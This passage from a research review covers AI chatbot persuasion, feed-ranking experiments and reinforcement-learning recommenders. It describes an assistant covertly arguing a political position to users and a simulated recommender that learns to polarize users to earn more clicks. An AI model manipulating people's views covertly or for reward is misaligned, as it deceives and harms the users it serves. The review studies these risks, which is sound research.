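Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found no benefit from conversation, in a much smaller study in Hebrew. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. They then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed the questions on the messaging app Telegram, with GPT-4 or another person. People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with GPT-4 and 18.4% after reading its paragraphs. With human partners, they changed 23.6% after chatting and 21.2% after reading.

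Groups of 50 are far too small to rule out an advantage of 40%. The study also counted any change of answer, whether or not it brought someone closer to the bot's position, and some people who already agreed with the bot's paragraph changed their answer. If the amount of text matters, the chat version had another disadvantage, because a second model shortened each of the bot's messages before sending it.

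### Shortening the chatbot's replies

The best evidence on volume comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with people in text chats about ten British policy issues but did not test a written message. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did and, in a later study, 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

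In these chats the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore had the AI write about as much as a debater, at about the same speed. Its lead over the debaters, who by then had practised against it, disappeared. Checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of turns hardly changed, but the AI's effect on people's opinions fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14.

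That is a loss of 30%. In the 2025 experiment, replacing the conversation with a short message reduced the effect by 29% to 34%. Making the replies shorter and slower therefore reduced the effect about as much as removing the dialogue. The two studies used different models and issues, and the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of dialogue comes from the extra text.

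A direct test of conversation against a written message would give people a static essay as long as the full conversation, or about 1,900 words at 294 words per reply and 6.5 turns. Few people would finish a political essay that long from a stranger, but participants in the 2025 experiment kept chatting well after they could have left. Dialogue may persuade partly by getting people to read more than they otherwise would, which is useful to a persuader even if the exchange itself has no other effect.

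### Video advertisements

Political campaigns rely heavily on video, so researchers have also compared chatbots with real advertisements. The second experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025 covered 5,267 people and three issues: tuition for undocumented immigrants, transgender people's use of toilets, and the minimum wage. Some participants watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and others talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly the same share of each group ended up on the side they had been urged to take. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better, by 0.059 points.

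Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models and 12,988 participants. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short video by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to display. The researchers instead took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

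One-way video on immigration had about the same effect as before, so the chatbots had improved. The researchers attribute this to the models' greater general ability. But the newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments. The earlier chatbots were told to listen, build rapport and use simple language, while the newer ones were told simply to persuade, in half the cases with facts. The experiment can't separate these possible causes. It also compares a human on video with a machine in text, so dialogue is only one of several differences.

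These experiments suggest that the number of factual claims isn't the only thing that makes conversation persuasive. The prompt to use many facts, which had worked best in Britain, gave no overall advantage here. In a follow-up in November 2025, which had no advertisement, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that suggested concrete steps, such as calling a state representative, had the largest shifts in opinion, while sources and numbers were barely related to the shift. These are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded.

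### Signatures and donations

Most of these studies measured people's opinions, but a campaign usually wants people to act. In the last part of the experiment with expert humans, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment compared the AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and talking to a canvasser raised them by 6.6 pence.

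Every participant in that study had a conversation, including those in the control group, so the result doesn't show that conversation raised more than a good fundraising letter would have. It does show that the AI was a better conversation partner than the canvassers, at least in text.

The effects were also fairly short-lived. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers on how much they gave. In the opinion studies, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

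A written appeal might do better or worse relative to a conversation when the goal is to get people to act rather than to change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with neutral conversations.

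Across versions of the chatbot, there was almost no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on petition signing. Asking for facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, and gained signatures mostly from people who already did. Someone who already agrees may need only a reminder and a link, which a static message can provide. The 41% to 52% advantage of conversation was measured only for opinions, so it may not apply to petitions, donations or votes.

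### The cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot can win a lasting vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign advertising. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so one extra vote takes 20 conversations. On Prolific, a paid survey site, a conversation cost $2.39, or $48 per vote. Recruiting people on Meta's platforms without offering payment cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per vote. Offering a dollar lowered this to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per vote, but that includes people who typed only one statement. Counting only people who typed at least two raises the cost per vote to about $73.

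For the advertisements, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand views and a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, based on the most pessimistic expert's estimate. One vote then takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

Small changes in these assumptions reverse the result. With the experts' median estimate instead, an advertising vote costs about $7. With the pessimistic estimate but Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, it costs $5 to $16. If the effects of the stronger chatbots from the August 2025 experiment last as well as those of the earlier models, they might lower the cost of a chatbot vote to between $30 and $50, which is still more than advertising costs in either case.

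Chatbots are also harder to scale. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. After that, a campaign would have to find people who are less willing to talk, and probably pay more for each one.

### How many readers replace a conversation

The experiments make it possible to calculate how large an audience a static message needs in order to match a given number of conversations:

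readers needed = conversations × (effect of a conversation ÷ effect of the message)

If a conversation has a 41% larger effect than a written message, 10,000 conversations have the same total effect as 14,100 people reading the message, or 15,200 if the conversation's effect is 52% larger. The other experiments give different ratios.

| Comparison | Conversation's effect relative to the static version | Readers or viewers needed to match 10,000 conversations |
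|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and its 200-word message | 1.41 | 14,100 |
| GPT-4.5 and its 200-word message | 1.52 | 15,200 |
| GPT-4 and its generic message, United States | no reliable difference | about 10,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and campaign advertisements | no reliable difference | about 10,000 |
| Four models from 2025 and an immigration video | 1.50 | 15,000 |
| The same models and a minimum-wage advertisement | 2.3 | 23,000 |

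The formula assumes that both effects fade at the same rate, as they did in the immigration experiment. If the message's effect lasted only half as well as the conversation's, the numbers in the first two rows would double to about 28,000 and 30,000. The formula also assumes that readers are as attentive as paid participants, but most people who scroll past a political text are less attentive than that.

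Even so, a recommender that can show a written message to millions of people needs very few of them to read it properly to match the effect of inviting them to a conversation. The paid invitation on Meta's platforms led to only 73 conversations of at least two statements. If the advertisement had carried the argument itself, 103 to 111 attentive readers, about 1.3% of the people who saw it, would have matched the effect of those conversations.

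### A chatbot that raises the subject itself

A company with a popular chatbot might find it easier to reach people by conversation, since its users are already talking to it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an assistant could change its users' political views. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups. For some, the assistant began to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, and at most once a session.

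After eight weeks, this covert persuasion had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

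The main obstacle was getting conversations to the subject of basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, even though participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week and the researchers had picked the subject because it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and personal finances. The researchers then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 40% of the group had still not encountered the argument.

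Some people never saw the covert arguments, but that explains only part of the gap. If the arguments had no effect on those people, they moved the opinions of the other 60% by about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is less persuasive than a discussion, and the timing also favoured the open conversation, because the survey came straight after it but weeks after some of the covert remarks.

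The experiment is also relevant to Barnes's prediction that an assistant could earn trust on everyday questions and then use it to influence people's opinions. Trust in this assistant rose during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but weekly surveys showed no sign that its influence grew over the following eight weeks. Two months is short for the kind of relationship Barnes had in mind, so a slower effect remains possible.

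The assistant could persuade people when the subject did come up. In the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it and gave some of them a version that presented social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.101 three weeks later. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade its users openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. When persuasion is open, others can also prepare people for it. Even a general warning before the conversation offers some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

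## Changing political attitudes by ranking a social media feed

Unlike the covert assistant, a social media feed doesn't depend on politics coming up, because about half the posts people see on X (formerly Twitter) are already political. Other users write all the arguments. The software only chooses which posts to show and in what order, without using a persona or dialogue.

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how software sampled and ranked posts affected what people came to believe. Results from real platforms have been less consistent, with some experiments finding changes in political attitudes and others finding none, even when the feed changed a great deal.

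### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

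Before the experiment, 1,206 participants (about a quarter) had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments, which measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
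|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 pp | −1.6 pp |
| Republican issues among their policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Found the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 pp | −1.0 pp |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 pp | −0.8 pp |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 pp | +0.2 pp |
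| Followed a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 pp | −0.7 pp |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed the usual threshold, and none of the effects of switching off were significant. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. It also raised an index of engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations.

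The algorithm did not make people feel more Republican, and it had no detectable effect on *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, while views on a current court case or a foreign leader are easier to shift.

The researchers asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The feeds differed much more in the types of accounts they showed. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The average post in the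 algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes.

Opinion seems to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Democrats' views hardly changed, even though the conservative share of political posts in their feeds rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. That was a larger relative increase than for Republicans and independents, whose feeds went from 52.4% to 54.2% conservative. In Zaller's terms, the algorithm led Democrats to receive more conservative messages but not to accept them.

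These results don't show that anyone at X designed the algorithm to favour conservatives, though the effect on users is the same either way. An independent expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks the algorithm promotes highly engaging content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

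### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Switching off the algorithm may not reverse any conservative shift it caused, and Gauthier and colleagues explain why by looking at the accounts people follow. When someone moves to the algorithmic feed, it shows them posts by conservative activists they have never followed. Some people like these posts and follow the activists. Switching the algorithm off then reorders the posts and removes those from accounts the person doesn't follow, but the activists' posts remain because the chronological feed includes everyone the person follows.

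The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithmic feed during the experiment. Those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, and 28% more by conservative activists. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

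However, the claim that the effect lasts comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began. The experiment never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. People on the chronological feed had actively selected it, and on average they were older, better educated and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, and judging by the margins of error, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much people like to control what they see.

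New follows may not be the whole explanation either, because an opinion can outlast the posts that led to it. Someone who has decided that the Trump investigations are unfair may still think so after the posts about them disappear, whichever accounts they follow. Switching the algorithm off would then also appear to have no effect, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

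Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that changing how a feed was ranked did not change political attitudes. It came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their polarization, political knowledge and key attitudes did not change significantly.

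In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but made it show less content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among 23,377 people, content from these sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Again, there was no detectable change in any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

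Both experiments took something away from people who had already used Facebook's algorithm, in many cases for years. This makes them comparable to switching off X's algorithm, which had no detectable effect on attitudes either. Such tests can show whether removing an algorithm would change people's views within three months, but not how much the algorithm had already shaped those views.

Facebook also contains much less politics than X. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. If the demotion cut them by a third, as it did for like-minded content in general, it removed about one political post per hundred posts in a typical feed. On X, 47% to 50% of posts were political, so a change in ranking could affect far more of them.

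Finally, the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was large but could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That is almost exactly the size of the shift Gauthier and colleagues found on X, and several times larger than the effects later experiments on hostility have detected. The Facebook experiment could therefore have missed a real effect of that smaller size.

Surveys at the end of a study may also miss brief reactions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual tweets. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm left people feeling worse about their political opponents, and better about their own side, than tweets from the chronological feed. It is unclear whether such reactions build into lasting attitudes.

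### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The experiments above replaced one general-purpose feed with another or demoted a broad class of sources. A more direct way to reduce hostility is to find the posts that express it and move them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the months before the 2024 election (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed, sent it to a server to be reordered and displayed the result a few seconds later.

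An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how a language model identified hostile posts. The model first picked out the political posts, then checked each one for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy. These signs included partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

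The study lasted ten days, with three days of normal use followed by seven of changed rankings. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed all hostile posts further down the feed. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

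The researchers measured feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Each result only just reached statistical significance, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. The researchers detected no difference between how Republicans and Democrats responded.

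However, demotion changed exposure much more than insertion did. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Demotion removed about 15 hostile posts a day (a 91% cut), while insertion added about 4 (a 23% increase). Adding a hostile post may therefore do more harm than removing one does good, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

In the Northeastern Global News article *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said "We didn't remove anything" and explained that the team had wanted to avoid concerns about censorship. In the experiment that reduced hostility, every post was still there for anyone who scrolled far enough. But few people scroll that far, so demoting a post came close to removing it. Most participants didn't realize this was happening, and 74% said the extension had not affected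 their experience of X.

The change in ranking also affected people's emotions while they were using the feed. In short surveys placed among the posts, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness almost 4 points lower. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, but the difference in feelings towards the other party remained. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted after that.

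### Five rankers on three platforms

A week's treatment on one platform doesn't show whether the effect would continue for months or whether other kinds of ranking would work too. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They chose three ranking algorithms through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five to each treated participant's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including 2,729 in a control group who kept the platforms' normal rankings.

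When a participant opened a site, the extension took the first batch of posts, usually 30 to 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server sent back an altered list half a second later. The control group's posts made the same trip and came back unchanged, so that a slower feed could not explain the results. The five rankers altered the list in different ways:

- *Uprank Bridging* moves posts and comments up if they show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had trained software to recognize these qualities from human ratings of about 12,000 online comments. The ranker averages the scores and sorts the list by the result, without adding or removing anything.
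- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts penalties for insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar features. A thoughtful post that also insults somebody therefore moves up less, or moves down.
- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that should appeal to both sides. A language model estimates, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each post. The lower of the two estimates is the post's score, and it must be at least 3. A post that scores 5 with Republicans and 2 with Democrats fails, while one that scores 3 with both passes.
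- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradict popular ideas about the two parties, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. A language model selects them in advance from chosen sources and rejects conspiracy theories and posts designed to provoke outrage. The replacements alternate between liberal and conservative ones.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 credible news organizations with a range of political leanings, matched to topics that interest the user. News makes up at most 15% of the resulting feed.

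The first two rankers only sort posts, but they moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three also change which posts are available, but all five are still recommenders.

Together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Each ranker's estimated effect was a reduction, but only two of these effects were individually significant. *Add News* reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced it by 0.042.

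Penalizing hostile posts may matter more than rewarding constructive ones, since *Uprank Bridging* had no significant effect without the penalties. But the difference between the versions with and without penalties was within the margin of error. It is also unclear why *Add News* reduced hostility. Better knowledge of the news apparently wasn't the reason, since people who received the extra news did no better on a quiz about recent headlines.

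Part of the reduction in polarization came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, not just warmer towards the other. The usual definition counts this as less polarization, though liking their own party less doesn't necessarily make people friendlier to anyone. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly, but general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

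More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but only about 9,400 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, so it probably didn't create the effect. But the results describe people willing to keep a research tool on their computer for months, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

These findings are consistent with the earlier null results on polarization. The X experiment's estimate for switching the algorithm on was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of around 0.035 standard deviations either way. An effect of 0.027 falls within that range, and well within the range that the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could not rule out. Gauthier and colleagues also changed the whole feed at once, without targeting hostile material.

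### Time spent and enjoyment

Platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, so they are unlikely to keep a less hostile feed if it drives users away. People do seem to use a platform less when a chronological list replaces the algorithm. Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. On X, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm off, although this could be due to chance.

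Changing what the algorithm favours affects engagement much less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, visits, likes or reposts, whether they demoted hostile posts or added them. In the six-month experiment, active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. For comparison, the median participant in the ten-day experiment spent 19 minutes a day on X.

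The increase on X is surprising if the company already tunes its feed to keep people there as long as possible. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always face a trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. Only the *Diverse Approval* ranker reduced time on X. The extension recorded time only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the figures would not show whether the new rankings led people to move some of their browsing from one device to the other.

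Participants spent more time on social media, but their experience did not improve. They reported whether they had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, had a negative experience or seen something they thought bad for the world, and an index of these answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* caused most of the decline, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and because both rankers show posts from accounts that users never chose to follow. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had no significant effect on the index, so it offers the best combination of less hostility and little harm to the user's experience.

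An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds, also suggests that users don't miss hostile posts much. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by expected engagement, the second was chronological, and the third limited toxic posts and those from people who post unusually often.

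The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to think the people in their network were more hostile to the other party. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. But this feed did not significantly change partisan animosity, according to a reading note on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the paper that reports the experiment. None of the feeds significantly changed what people posted, liked or shared.

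### Small effects on a large audience

An effect of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale is small. Stray and colleagues note that the gap between the parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, so the rankers undid around two and a half years of growth. They also cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues, in which other methods of reducing polarization shrank the gap by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of those methods consisted of a single session, and Holliday and colleagues raised serious doubts about how long their effects last and how many people they could reach.

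A ranking change has the advantage that a platform can apply it to every user at once and leave it running. A method that produces a 5.4-degree reduction would have to reach 28% of the platform's users to match an average reduction of 1.5 degrees across all users, and it would have to be repeated whenever its effect wore off. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, and 28% of them is about 64 million people.

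Conversations that people have to agree to would have far less effect overall than the ranking change. At the 0.9% take-up that Chen and colleagues recorded, each conversation would have to shrink the gap by about 170 degrees to match the ranking change, which is impossible for almost anyone. If an assistant that people already use reached 60% of them, as the covert one eventually did, it would only have to shrink the gap by 2.5 degrees for each person reached, if the effect lasted.

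Small effects are hard to establish, though. In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) for the Bluesky study, one referee warned that feed experiments usually find effects far below 0.10 standard deviations and need samples at least ten times as large as the 1,600 people first proposed. The pooled result of the six-month experiment was significant only at the 5% level, but it is more believable because other experiments agree with it. Piccardi's team found a change of about 2 degrees, and an earlier study by Levy, in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the opposing political side, found a reduction of almost 1 degree.

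A real change to a platform could have a larger effect than these experiments suggest. The extensions worked only in web browsers, and Makin reported in *Scientific American* that Piccardi's team was still exploring a version for phone apps. The experiments also couldn't change what other people posted. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and journalists might write fewer outraged posts, and everyone's feed would improve further. But people who write for attention might learn which phrases a classifier labels as compassionate and use them without being any less hostile.

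No published trial appears to compare a re-ranked feed with an AI conversation aimed at reducing hostility. The nearest equivalent is a large comparison of 25 short treatments, which inspired the format of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. One treatment was a chatbot that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about the other party's policies. It reduced hostility less than several one-way treatments did, including a video of friendly contact between opponents, which had the largest effect. This was only one chatbot, built for one purpose, and a modern conversational model might do better, but the result gives no reason to think that reducing hostility requires dialogue.

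Measured in standard deviations, seven weeks of X's algorithm moved opinions on particular political issues about a third as far as a single open conversation did in the eight-week experiment on basic income, and more than three times as far as that experiment's covert assistant did. This comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different opinions, and because participants were surveyed right after the open conversation, before its effect could fade.

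## Recommenders trained to keep users for the long term

In the feed experiments, ranking changed people's attitudes either as a side effect or because researchers had designed it to. A recommender could also learn to change people because doing so gets more clicks. It could do this without a persona, dialogue or delegated action, as long as its training goal covered a long enough period.

### Recommendation as reinforcement learning

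Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. At each step the software is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the action affects which state comes next. For a feed, the state is the user's preferences and history, the action is the item shown, and the reward is a click or the number of minutes watched. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that makes the total reward as large as possible:

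total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward from the first item, r₂ the reward from the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next click matters, and engineers call the recommender *myopic*. If γ is 0.95, a click twenty steps later counts for about a third as much as a click now.

Suppose a video app can show a user one of two topics. The user clicks on topic A half the time, however often it appears. They click on topic B 30% of the time for the first three showings and 80% of the time after that, because by then their tastes have changed. Without discounting, the expected clicks are:

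| Number of showings | Always topic A | Always topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.9 + 5.6 = 6.5 |

The best policy is to stay with A if there are four showings and to show B if there are ten. The user, the topics and the reward for a click are the same in both cases, so the longer horizon alone creates the incentive to change the user. A higher discount factor, γ, has the same effect. If the showings never end, showing B earns more reward whenever γ is above about 0.74.

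The software only needs data from which to learn that showing topic B leads to higher totals later, perhaps data from other users who have already seen B many times. It doesn't need any concept of changing somebody. The totals would be the same whether B was opera, which can take a few evenings to appreciate, or gambling tips.

### User tampering

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender can predict its users better if it makes them more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) defined and simulated this risk in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which they first circulated in 2021.

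They point out that a real recommender can't observe preferences directly and has only a record of behaviour. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any account of what causes a click therefore has to include users' hidden interests.

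Kasirzadeh and Evans draw these causes as a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. Two of the routes from a recommendation to a reward are:

- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → the user's interests → later clicks → later reward

The designers want the software to use the first route, by showing people things they like. User tampering is *learnable* if the software can also raise its expected reward through the second route. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if it ever makes a recommendation that it would not have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect interests. Showing topic B for ten steps would count, because in that world the user's click rate on B would stay at 30%.

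To see whether ordinary training finds such strategies, the researchers simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each received 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. When users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule greatly simplifies a 2018 finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

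The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. It showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they had by then become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarize, mostly centrist articles.

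With the strongly left-wing user, the recommender loses about two clicks in the second quarter, because seven or eight articles each have a 10% chance of a click instead of 40%. It recovers them if the chance of a click in the second half rises from 40% to 55%. This is the same trade-off as in the example with topics A and B.

This shows that standard training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but not that the strategy would work on people, because the researchers built the polarizing effect into the simulated users. A much simpler policy earned about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced tampering when an alternative was nearly as good. But the simple policy also polarized users by accident, since about a third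 of its random articles came from the opposing side, so it is a poor guide to what a platform would lose by avoiding tampering altogether.

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) followed up the early version by explicitly rewarding recommenders for shifting simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr did not claim that any platform was doing this, or even that the technology of the time allowed it.

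### Penalizing changes in taste

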